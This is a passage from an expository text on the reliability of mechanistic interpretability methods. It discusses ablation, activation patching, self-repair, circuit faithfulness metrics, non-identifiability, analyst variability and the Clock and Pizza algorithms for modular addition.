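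Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these removals stopped only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that a particular transistor was specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

Transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of adding two numbers, and many different programs use the same ones, so no transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*. Removing a transistor might stop only one game because that game happens to need a certain operation while starting up, and a fourth game might need the same operation. The 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing may matter to programs that nobody tried.

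If disabling one transistor stopped only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another stopped only *Space Invaders*, the results would form a perfect double dissociation. It would be correct to infer that the two games depend on partly different transistors, but wrong to infer that each transistor is specialised for its game.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to neuroscience. A general-purpose processor reads its games from a cartridge, so nobody should expect to find a game inside it. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammalian brain has far more specialised parts. They also say that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Researchers who want to learn what a part does should therefore test the simplest task that uses it. Playing *Donkey Kong* and answering questions about history are both poor choices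 because each involves many operations.

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

In a neural network, researchers can remove exactly one part, put it back and try again, so they avoid the problem of Leborgne's extensive lesion. Ablation tests whether a part is necessary by checking whether the behaviour fails without it. Activation patching can test whether a part is sufficient. Researchers take a run that gives the wrong answer, replace only that part's activation with the one from a run that gives the right answer, and check whether the network now answers correctly.

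Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and two paths through the network, A and B, are involved. They could combine in at least three ways. Either path might be enough by itself. Both might be needed, for instance if A supplies the country and B supplies the request for a capital. Or B might be a backup that stays off unless A is missing. In the last two rows of the table, the starting prompt names no country, so the model gets the answer wrong until the researchers restore a path from the run about France.

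| Test | Either path is enough | Both are needed | B is a backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove nothing | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Remove A | Paris | Wrong | Paris |
| Remove B | Paris | Wrong | Paris |
| Remove both | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Restore only A | Paris | Wrong | Paris |
| Restore only B | Paris | Wrong | Wrong |

In the first column, either path is sufficient, so the model fails only when both are removed. Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination, a term from philosophy. A team that ablated one path at a time would see no change and wrongly conclude that neither matters. When the model needs both paths, removing either one makes it fail, so each is necessary, but neither is sufficient.

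No ablation in the table distinguishes the first column from the third, although the model uses B in only one of them. Restoring B does distinguish them, because a backup was off during the run about France, so there is nothing useful to copy. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of problem to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

Removing parts in pairs would reveal the redundancy, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Testing them all takes a lot of computing and creates a new multiple comparisons problem.

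Sufficiency is also easy to overstate. The three heads that did so well in Asiaee's recovery test come last in the chain and copy the chosen name to the output. Their activations already contain the earlier heads' results, so patching them in supplies most of the answer. These heads are sufficient only once other parts of the model have determined which name to copy.

A part can also be nearly sufficient without being strictly necessary. The 28 neurons that Llama uses to add months could perform almost all of their layer's function alone, but without them the model still did much better than guessing.

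### Later layers that make up for the loss

Wang's team found backup heads in GPT-2 small by accident. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how common such compensation is in a larger model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball).

Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

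The later layers were compensating. In one example, the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and those in layer 20 then contributed much more than usual. The team named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They also found that some late blocks of neurons normally lower the score of the leading answer. When an attention layer that supported the answer was missing, these blocks compensated by lowering the score less, rather than by taking over the layer's role.

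In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer adds 10 points to the score for "baseball", removing it would therefore lower the score by only about 3 points, and an ablation study would understate the layer's contribution by a factor of three.

The team also reports that compensation explained 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32. This means that the size of the layer's direct effect on a prompt closely predicted how strongly the later layers responded, not that they repaired 92% of the damage.

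People who recover from damage to Broca's area do so over weeks, and their brains may change in the process, whereas the model compensates within a single run, with no change to its weights. It is unclear why the model can do this. Wang's team had suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath's model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, which would favour networks that can compensate, but they call this conjecture.

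McGrath and colleagues studied one model, one kind of task and whole layers rather than single heads, so the 70% figure may not apply elsewhere. Later research on the subject includes *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). A small effect from ablating a part is weak evidence that the part is unimportant, and McGrath and colleagues think a network may be best able to do without its more important parts.

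### Patching through a path the model wasn't using

Compensation makes researchers miss parts that matter. Patching can also produce the opposite mistake. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network of three hidden units that returns whatever number it receives. For an input *x*, the hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

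0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*

The third unit carries the signal. The first has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

Researchers often patch a single direction, a fixed mixture of units, instead of a whole layer. Suppose they run the network on 1, which gives hidden units (1, 0, 1), and patch in the value from a run on 5 along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. Those two units add up to 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch raises each by 2. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the patch did not change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output. The patch instead took information from the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, and sent it through the second,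 which is normally dormant.

The team then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the right name. They used optimisation to find the direction that best changed the answer, first within a block of neurons in layer 8 that earlier work had found unimportant, and then in the model's residual stream after that layer. A 100% fall in the right name's lead would leave the two names level.

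| What they patched | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the running list | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

After the team removed the part of each direction that can't affect the output, the direction in the running list still worked, but the one in the block of neurons mostly stopped working. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in that block have no effect on its output, so an optimiser has many disconnected directions it can use.

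Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, such directions reflect how a network really spreads information across units. They argue that the test would reject even the third unit of the toy network. Removing the ineffective part of that unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this new direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

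This calculation is flawed because the patching formula in Makelov's paper needs a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length one gives exactly 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction also passes, because removing its ineffective part leaves that same direction. So the test doesn't distinguish good directions from bad ones in the toy network, and the case for it depends on the results from GPT-2.

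Wu and colleagues object more strongly to those results. They say that researchers whose patch changes 4.2% of answers have failed to find anything. A large fall in the right name's lead can also be unimportant. If that name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection, arguing that several parts often share a signal and that three parts with an effect this size would together change the answer.

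The two teams agree on the measurements. When Wu's team repeated the experiment, they changed 4% of answers through the block of neurons and about 70% through the running list. Both teams also agree that a direction found by an optimiser needs testing on new examples. In an experiment on facts, Makelov's team had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu's team point out that such a direction may only return the answer it was trained on.

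Patching the whole block is a simple safeguard. Doing so did not move the answer the intended way, so the block as a whole wasn't passing on the signal on these prompts. Makelov's team acknowledge that two directions inside the block might both carry the signal and cancel each other out, but they consider it implausible that this happens in every such block.

### Changing a fact where the model doesn't seem to store it

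Researchers can also alter a network's weights permanently. Suppose they want a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". A common method first uses patching to find the layer where the fact seems to be stored, then makes a small change to the weights *W* of that layer:

new output = *Wk* + (*v*·*k*)*u*

Here *k* is the layer's input. The researchers choose *v* so that *v*·*k* is large when the sentence is about the Eiffel Tower and close to zero otherwise, and they choose *u* to push the model towards "Rome". If the edit works, that seems to confirm they found the right layer.

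In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where patching locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. Edits can succeed in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. They list three questions that a successful edit does not answer: whether editing works better where the localisation is stronger, whether that place is necessary, and whether another place would work better.

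The formula suggests why, since it adds a new response to the Eiffel Tower whether or not the layer held the old one. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so an edit can also work through a dormant path. They cite other studies in which editing one fact often failed to change facts that follow from it. For example, an edited model might output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still give directions to it from Notre-Dame.

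Patching may still have located the fact correctly, since a layer can be important for recalling a fact even if a later layer is a better place to overwrite it. But a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored, just as making a model write "Rome" is weak evidence of how it used to arrive at "Paris".

### Testing a circuit against random ones

A circuit claim covers many parts, so researchers need to decide what would count as success. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned three requirements into statistical tests. In each, the null hypothesis (the assumption that stands unless the data contradict it) is that the circuit is good.

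- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. The null hypothesis puts the circuit's chance between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task, so its scores should be unrelated to the full model's. The team compares the observed relationship with what they get after shuffling the scores.
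- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter. The team adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of its connections and records how much the score changes. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times. Removing a real connection should change the score more than removing at least 90% of these irrelevant ones. They apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested.

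They applied the tests to six published circuits. Engineers had built two into small networks by translating a program into weights, so the correct circuit was known in advance. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing a sequence (built in) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Working out a proportion (built in) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
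| Continuing a repeated pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in a program's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the last task, the model has to finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The team could remove about half of the connections in the circuit for this task, and about a fifth of those in the name circuit, without making either circuit much less faithful.

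A pass means only that the data did not contradict the null hypothesis, which is easy with little data. On ten prompts, a circuit that outscored the full model eight times would still pass the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so it fails a circuit that always scores slightly below the model but passes one that scores far too high half the time and far too low the other half.

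They therefore added two easier tests that compare a circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit passes at the usual 5% level if it beats at least 96 of them, which is evidence that it beats more than 90% of random circuits in general. The name and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the entire model. The two circuits from smaller models were more faithful than random circuits 30% as large as those models.

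The second easy test compares the damage from removing the circuit with that from removing a random one of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random ones came from the rest of the model, but the documentation circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. Removing the name or year circuit did more harm than removing the entire model. This odd result disappeared when the team set the removed parts to zero instead of using values from a similar prompt, so the damage depends partly on what replaces the removed parts.

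The four circuits are clearly better than random selections, but they are not complete and exact descriptions of where the model does each task. The tests also don't show how a circuit works. Someone could find exactly the right connections for choosing a later year and still be wrong about whether the model compares two numbers or looks up a memorised list.

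## Repeating the analysis with other settings, analysts and training runs

Each circuit that Shi and colleagues tested resulted from one team's analysis choices. Another competent team might have chosen differently and found a different circuit. Brain-imaging researchers have measured how much such choices affect results in their field.

### Seventy teams, one dataset

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues asked 70 research teams to analyse the same fMRI scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Every team tested the same nine hypotheses, each linking activity in a particular brain region to a feature of the task, such as the size of a possible gain. The teams used their usual methods, and no two teams used exactly the same ones.

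Fifty-nine teams supported one hypothesis, and only four supported each of three others. Between 15 and 26 teams supported each of the remaining five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority; an even split would be 50%. At least four teams found a significant result for each hypothesis, so a researcher who tried enough of these methods could have published support for any of the nine.

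Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams' brain maps showed roughly the opposite pattern to most of the others. Four of these teams had failed to separate the effect of a possible gain from the brain's general response to the task.

The teams agreed more about the strength of the signal across the brain than about the final yes-or-no answers. Before applying a threshold, each team had a map of how strongly every voxel responded. Within the largest group of similar maps, the average correlation between teams ranged from 0.44 to 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. *Go Figure*, an article about how neuroscientists present images, points out that people usually cite the study for the disagreement and overlook this agreement. But when Botvinik-Nezer's team applied the same threshold and the same definition of each region to everyone's maps, the answers still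 varied about as much.

The combined maps supported four hypotheses, three of which most teams had rejected. A majority vote among analysts can therefore mislead, perhaps because a real effect falls just short of the threshold in most analyses.

Analysts also disagree about data from fNIRS, which measures brain activity using near-infrared light. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports an exercise similar to the fMRI one, in which nearly 80% of 38 teams agreed on the results for whole groups of people.

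### When the evidence fits many explanations

If analysts disagree because their data are noisy, more data should lead them to agree. But sometimes even unlimited data can't settle the question. For example, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't work out what they are, however precisely the total is measured.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its unknown quantities, θ, always lead to different distributions of observations, *P*:

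if *θ*₁ ≠ *θ*₂, then *P*(*θ*₁) ≠ *P*(*θ*₂)

In the example, the pairs (3, 7) and (4, 6) give the same total, so the two numbers are not identifiable. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers have agreed to use.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this holds for networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this checks for "A or B, but not both". Another checks for "A without B" and "B without A", and outputs 1 if either is true. Both always give the same answer but go through different intermediate steps.

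The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team first looked for circuits that could compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in every way consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be running. A place counted only if changing the activations there always changed the answer as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

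In networks with hidden layers of two neurons, the median number of explanations was 38 when the team started from circuits and 8 when they started from algorithms. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

The problem is somewhat less serious than these numbers suggest. The team counted two explanations as incompatible if they placed the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the circuits may differ by only a connection or two. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so researchers have little behaviour to use in telling explanations apart. When the team trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop beyond four gates.

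The problem persisted with more complicated data. The team trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then searched its last few layers, which had only three neurons each before the single output, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one in the team's experiments.

How much it matters that several explanations work depends on what they are for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind having several explanations. But a team that wants to know which algorithm the network uses needs evidence that rules out the others.

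In their paper on dead salmon artefacts, Méloux and colleagues argue that small choices in an analysis matter so much because many explanations can fit about equally well. The choice of prompts, method or threshold can then determine which one a team reports.

### What counts as removing the rest

A circuit's faithfulness score can also depend on how researchers remove the rest of the network. Wang's team reported that their circuit for choosing the correct name preserved 87% of the margin by which GPT-2 small favors that name over the wrong one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods. Some gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit's margin was larger than the full model's, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favored the wrong name.

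Miller and colleagues list six choices a researcher has to make when removing parts of a network. These include whether to remove whole components or only the connections between them, whether to do so at every word or only at particular ones, and what value to use as a replacement, such as zero, an average, or the value from another prompt. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

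Wang's team described their circuit as a set of connections at particular words, but tested it by removing whole attention heads. When Miller and colleagues removed individual connections at those words, the median score was well over 100%. This method matches the original description most closely, so the high score is a problem for the claim that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether analysts average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's lead is 2 on both. The circuit's average lead is 2 and the model's is 2.5, so faithfulness is 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang's team used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second. They also found that scores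 varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a circuit can match the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

Different methods sometimes give different answers because they measure different things. For example, one of the small networks that engineers built from a known program calculates the proportion of letters so far that are *x*. One of its connections carries the position of each letter. Setting that connection to zero destroys information the program needs, but replacing its value with the value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text. Researchers would therefore include the connection in the circuit if they used zeros, but could leave it out if they used values from other texts.

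When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automatic search methods all recovered it perfectly. Some disagreements between published circuits may therefore disappear once researchers state exactly what they removed and what they put in its place. But a reader who wants to know how a model does a task will still find that the answer depends on a technical setting.

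### New prompts and new search settings

Changing the prompts can also change which circuit a search finds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran automatic searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have ten connections each and share five, their index is 5/15, or 0.33.

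To imitate collecting a new sample, they drew prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set was the same size. They did this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. The average index between the resulting circuits was 0.56, about what two circuits of 100 connections each would get if they shared 72. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with reworded prompts. Resampling may disrupt the search more because each new set leaves out roughly a third of the original prompts, so the search has fewer distinct examples.

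Part of this variation is in the network itself. The team measured the exact effect of individual connections in GPT-2 small and found that it often varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The fast approximations researchers usually use were noisier, often varying by more than the average.

The search settings made an even larger difference in the instruction-trained version of Llama. On the task of choosing a later year, two reasonable settings gave circuits that shared only three connections out of 35. On the task of choosing the right name, two circuits shared one connection out of 14.

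However, the circuits for choosing the right name were very poor. They had 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Unsuccessful searches are likely to disagree, so these results are weaker evidence about circuits that do reproduce a model's behaviour. The circuits for choosing a later year were better, and most differed from the model on about 20% of prompts.

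Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from a lack of identifiability, because circuits that change from sample to sample might stabilize with more prompts or better approximations. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled sets. They also note that their index weights all connections equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by connections that vary between samples.

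### Thousands of ways to analyse one model

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied many choices at once and measured how often the final explanation changed. This also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems reach their decisions. If a company files an explanation based on a circuit, another analyst using the same tool should be able to reach a compatible one.

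The study used GPT-2 small and the task of choosing the right name. Mahale varied the search method, the kind of ablation, the altered prompts used for comparison, the measure of success, the threshold, the wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale preregistered the analysis and drafted an abstract in advance for each of the two possible outcomes.

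One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 preregistered specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the preregistered rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers mattered most (early, middle or late) and how many components were involved.

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different claims. Suppose five analysts study a model, and three conclude that the early layers matter most while two choose the late layers. There are ten possible pairs of analysts. Three pairs agree on the early layers and one pair agrees on the late layers, so the other six disagree and the flip rate is 60%. In general,

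*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of analysts and *n* is the number who made a particular claim, added up over all the claims. In the example this is 1 − (3×2 + 2×1)/(5×4), which is also 60%.

The flip rate in the study was 73.2%. The specifications produced nine different claims, so the highest possible rate was about 89%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of specifications, was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and involves many components. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it depends mainly on late layers and involves few components. Mahale had decided in advance that even under the most lenient standard, a company could file a claim only if at least 80% of specifications agreed.

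Requiring everyone to use the same measure of success would lower the flip rate most, but only to 59.4%. Requiring the same random sample of prompts would lower it by only about 0.1 percentage points. The sample may still matter, because fixing one choice has little effect on the overall rate while six others vary.

The circuits themselves had little in common. In the median pair, only 4% of the connections found in either circuit were in both, about 13 times the overlap expected by chance for circuits of typical size. The overlap is low partly because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A 10-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one has an overlap of only 0.1% with it, and about 18% of pairs combined those two sizes.

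Circuit size also affects the claims. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same claim, almost certainly the one about early layers and many components. So the two most common claims partly reflect a difference between large and small circuits. To control for size, Mahale reduced the claim to layers alone and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the preregistered limit of 20%.

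A comparison with random circuits shows how much size can distort the results. Mahale drew random sets of connections, matched in size to the real circuits. Across all sizes together, the random circuits had a lower flip rate than the real ones (67.7% compared with 73.2%), but with size held fixed, they had a higher one (42.3% compared with 27.5%). The table gives flip rates for some of the sizes, using claims that include the number of components.

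| Connections in each circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, real circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random set of 1,000 connections touches every attention head and block of neurons in the model, so it always leads to the same claim. Pooling circuits of different sizes therefore makes the random ones look very consistent. Small circuits allow a more informative comparison. Among them, those the searches found led to the same claim more often than random ones did, so the searches do find something about the model.

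The 27.1% figure also averages very different cases. The flip rate was zero for circuits of 5,000 or more connections, but ranged from about 34% to 58% for smaller sizes. Researchers usually want small circuits, because an explanation that involves every part of the model is not very informative.

All these figures come from one small model and one task. Mahale preregistered a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper came out, and says it is unclear whether larger models would give higher or lower rates. The rule for accepting circuits also rejected 78% of the specifications that used one measure of success but less than 1% of those that used another, so a single measure accounts for 52% of the accepted specifications. A different mix of measures would probably change the exact flip rate.

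### Different circuits, same computation?

The low overlap between circuits would be unimportant if circuits with different connections still did the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence of this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

In one study, researchers used a copying task in which the prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and the model has to continue with D. They made separate sets of prompts from rare, moderately common and common words, and searched for circuits in five Pythia models. The 75 circuits differed according to how common the words were, which might suggest that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

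Circuits found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between word groups also worked, which suggests that the models use the same internal representation for rare and common words.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different parts of the network. Their method correctly found two circuits that did different things. It could still have missed very small differences in the copying task, or differences that appear only at particular words.

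Mahale replies that circuits performing the same computation should succeed and fail on the same prompts. The circuits in the GPT-2 study agreed about 60% of the time on whether they got a prompt right, but much of this agreement is expected by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right on 60% of prompts, and whose errors are unrelated, will both be right on 36% and both wrong on 16%, for a total agreement of 52%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa for Mahale's circuits was 0.015.

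This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but many of them barely do the task. The smallest circuits, which make up a third of the total, were right only about half the time, while the full model ranks the right name higher on more than 99% of prompts. If two circuits fail in different ways, that is weak evidence that the model has more than one mechanism. Kappa was also low for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, but they made few errors to compare. Different kinds of ablation could also cause different errors in circuits that share a mechanism.

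The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou's team used one search method and chose settings that gave fairly faithful circuits, while Mahale included every combination that passed a rule. A useful next test would be to swap activations between only the accurate circuits from Mahale's study.

### The clock and the pizza

Besides varying the analysis of a single network, researchers can train the network again and see whether it learns the same method. They have done this most thoroughly with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that with 12 numbers, 9 + 5 is 2.

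Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers learned this task. The networks place each number at a point on a circle and add two numbers by adding their angles. To add 3 and 5 on a clock face, a network would add turns of 90° and 150° to get 240°, which is 8 o'clock. The researchers confirmed this by examining the weights and ablating the patterns the method depends on.

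Neural networks don't all do modular addition this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that learned another method. Zhong and colleagues, who wrote the paper, called the original method the Clock and the new one the Pizza, because it works inside the circle rather than around its edge.

A Pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 3 and 5 on a clock face lies in the direction of 4, which is half of 8. The midpoint of 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10, and 9 + 11 also comes to 8 on a clock. All pairs that add up to 8 have their midpoints on the line from 4 to 10, so the network can find the answer from the line. If *a* and *b* are the angles of the two numbers, the midpoint is

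cos((*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos((*a* + *b*)/2), sin((*a* + *b*)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets gives the direction, which depends only on the sum. The first part gives the distance from the centre. It can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side, so the network has to ignore the sign. Ordinary neurons can do this easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs.

The Pizza networks were trained with different settings from the original run. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, explain that these settings, including how freely the network's attention could vary, affected which method it learned. Zhong and colleagues also found both methods in the same network. Nanda's explanation was still right about the networks it described but did not cover every network that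 could do the task.

The distinction between Clock and Pizza networks later became less clear. Researchers had identified Pizza networks by the way the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports the same dependence in Clock networks.

McCracken and colleagues argue that both kinds of network follow a more general method, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone leaves several possibilities, but only 10 fits both. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on one of several circles. Each circle narrows down the answer, and together they single it out. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of several designs and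 depths, with many clock sizes.

This may be the right level of description for finding what all these networks have in common, though any more general description would fit more networks. Predicting what happens after removing the attention heads still requires knowing whether the network multiplies angles or averages points.

### Shuffles and multiplication

Addition on a clock is a group operation. Another is performing one shuffle of a pack of cards after another, which always has the same result as some single shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues extended Nanda's explanation to such operations. They proposed that networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and combine shuffles by multiplying their matrices.

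Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and reached a different conclusion. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's group found circuits based on cosets, which are sets of related shuffles. For example, one coset could contain all the shuffles that move the top card to the bottom. A network can work out the combined shuffle by finding which cosets contain it.

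Both papers had passed peer review. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, report that in a third paper, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined the explanations in a single framework and found that each was partly correct, but that differences in experimental methods had made them hard to compare. Lan and colleagues use the case to argue for a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed tests and corrections that are too small for a paper of their own.

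A poor choice of measurement can also make networks that use the same method appear to use different ones. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use a messier method than those that learn modular addition, because their activations contained every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the extra frequencies came from using a mathematical tool designed for addition, and that only a few frequencies remain with the equivalent tool for multiplication.

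The networks turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. For example, to multiply 4 (2²) by 8 (2³) with numbers that wrap around at 11, a network can add the exponents to get 2⁵, which is 32, or 10 after wrapping around. The earlier researchers had correctly measured all those frequencies but wrongly took them as a sign of a different kind of algorithm.

### Findings that recur

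Some findings recur in other networks. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared in a text and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway". Researchers have found these heads in transformers of many sizes. Several image-recognition networks with different designs also have neurons that detect curves at particular angles.

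*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists other examples. Gould and colleagues found attention heads in several families of models that move from one item in a sequence to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday. Tigges and colleagues followed the circuit for choosing the right name through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The overall method stayed the same, although the heads that carried it out changed.

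These findings are easier to repeat partly because they describe what a head does rather than where it is. Anyone can give a new model a random sequence of words twice and check whether, during the repeat, any head attends to the word that came after the current word the first time. A search for the best match among hundreds of heads still needs a control, because some head will always score highest, even if none of them does this.

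Exact matches between individual neurons are much less common. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points, and found that only about 1–5% of neurons responded to the same words in every model. Many of these neurons had a clear interpretation, which makes them natural examples to publish. Unless unit 212 is one of these exceptions, a retrained Model 7 would probably have no close copy of it.
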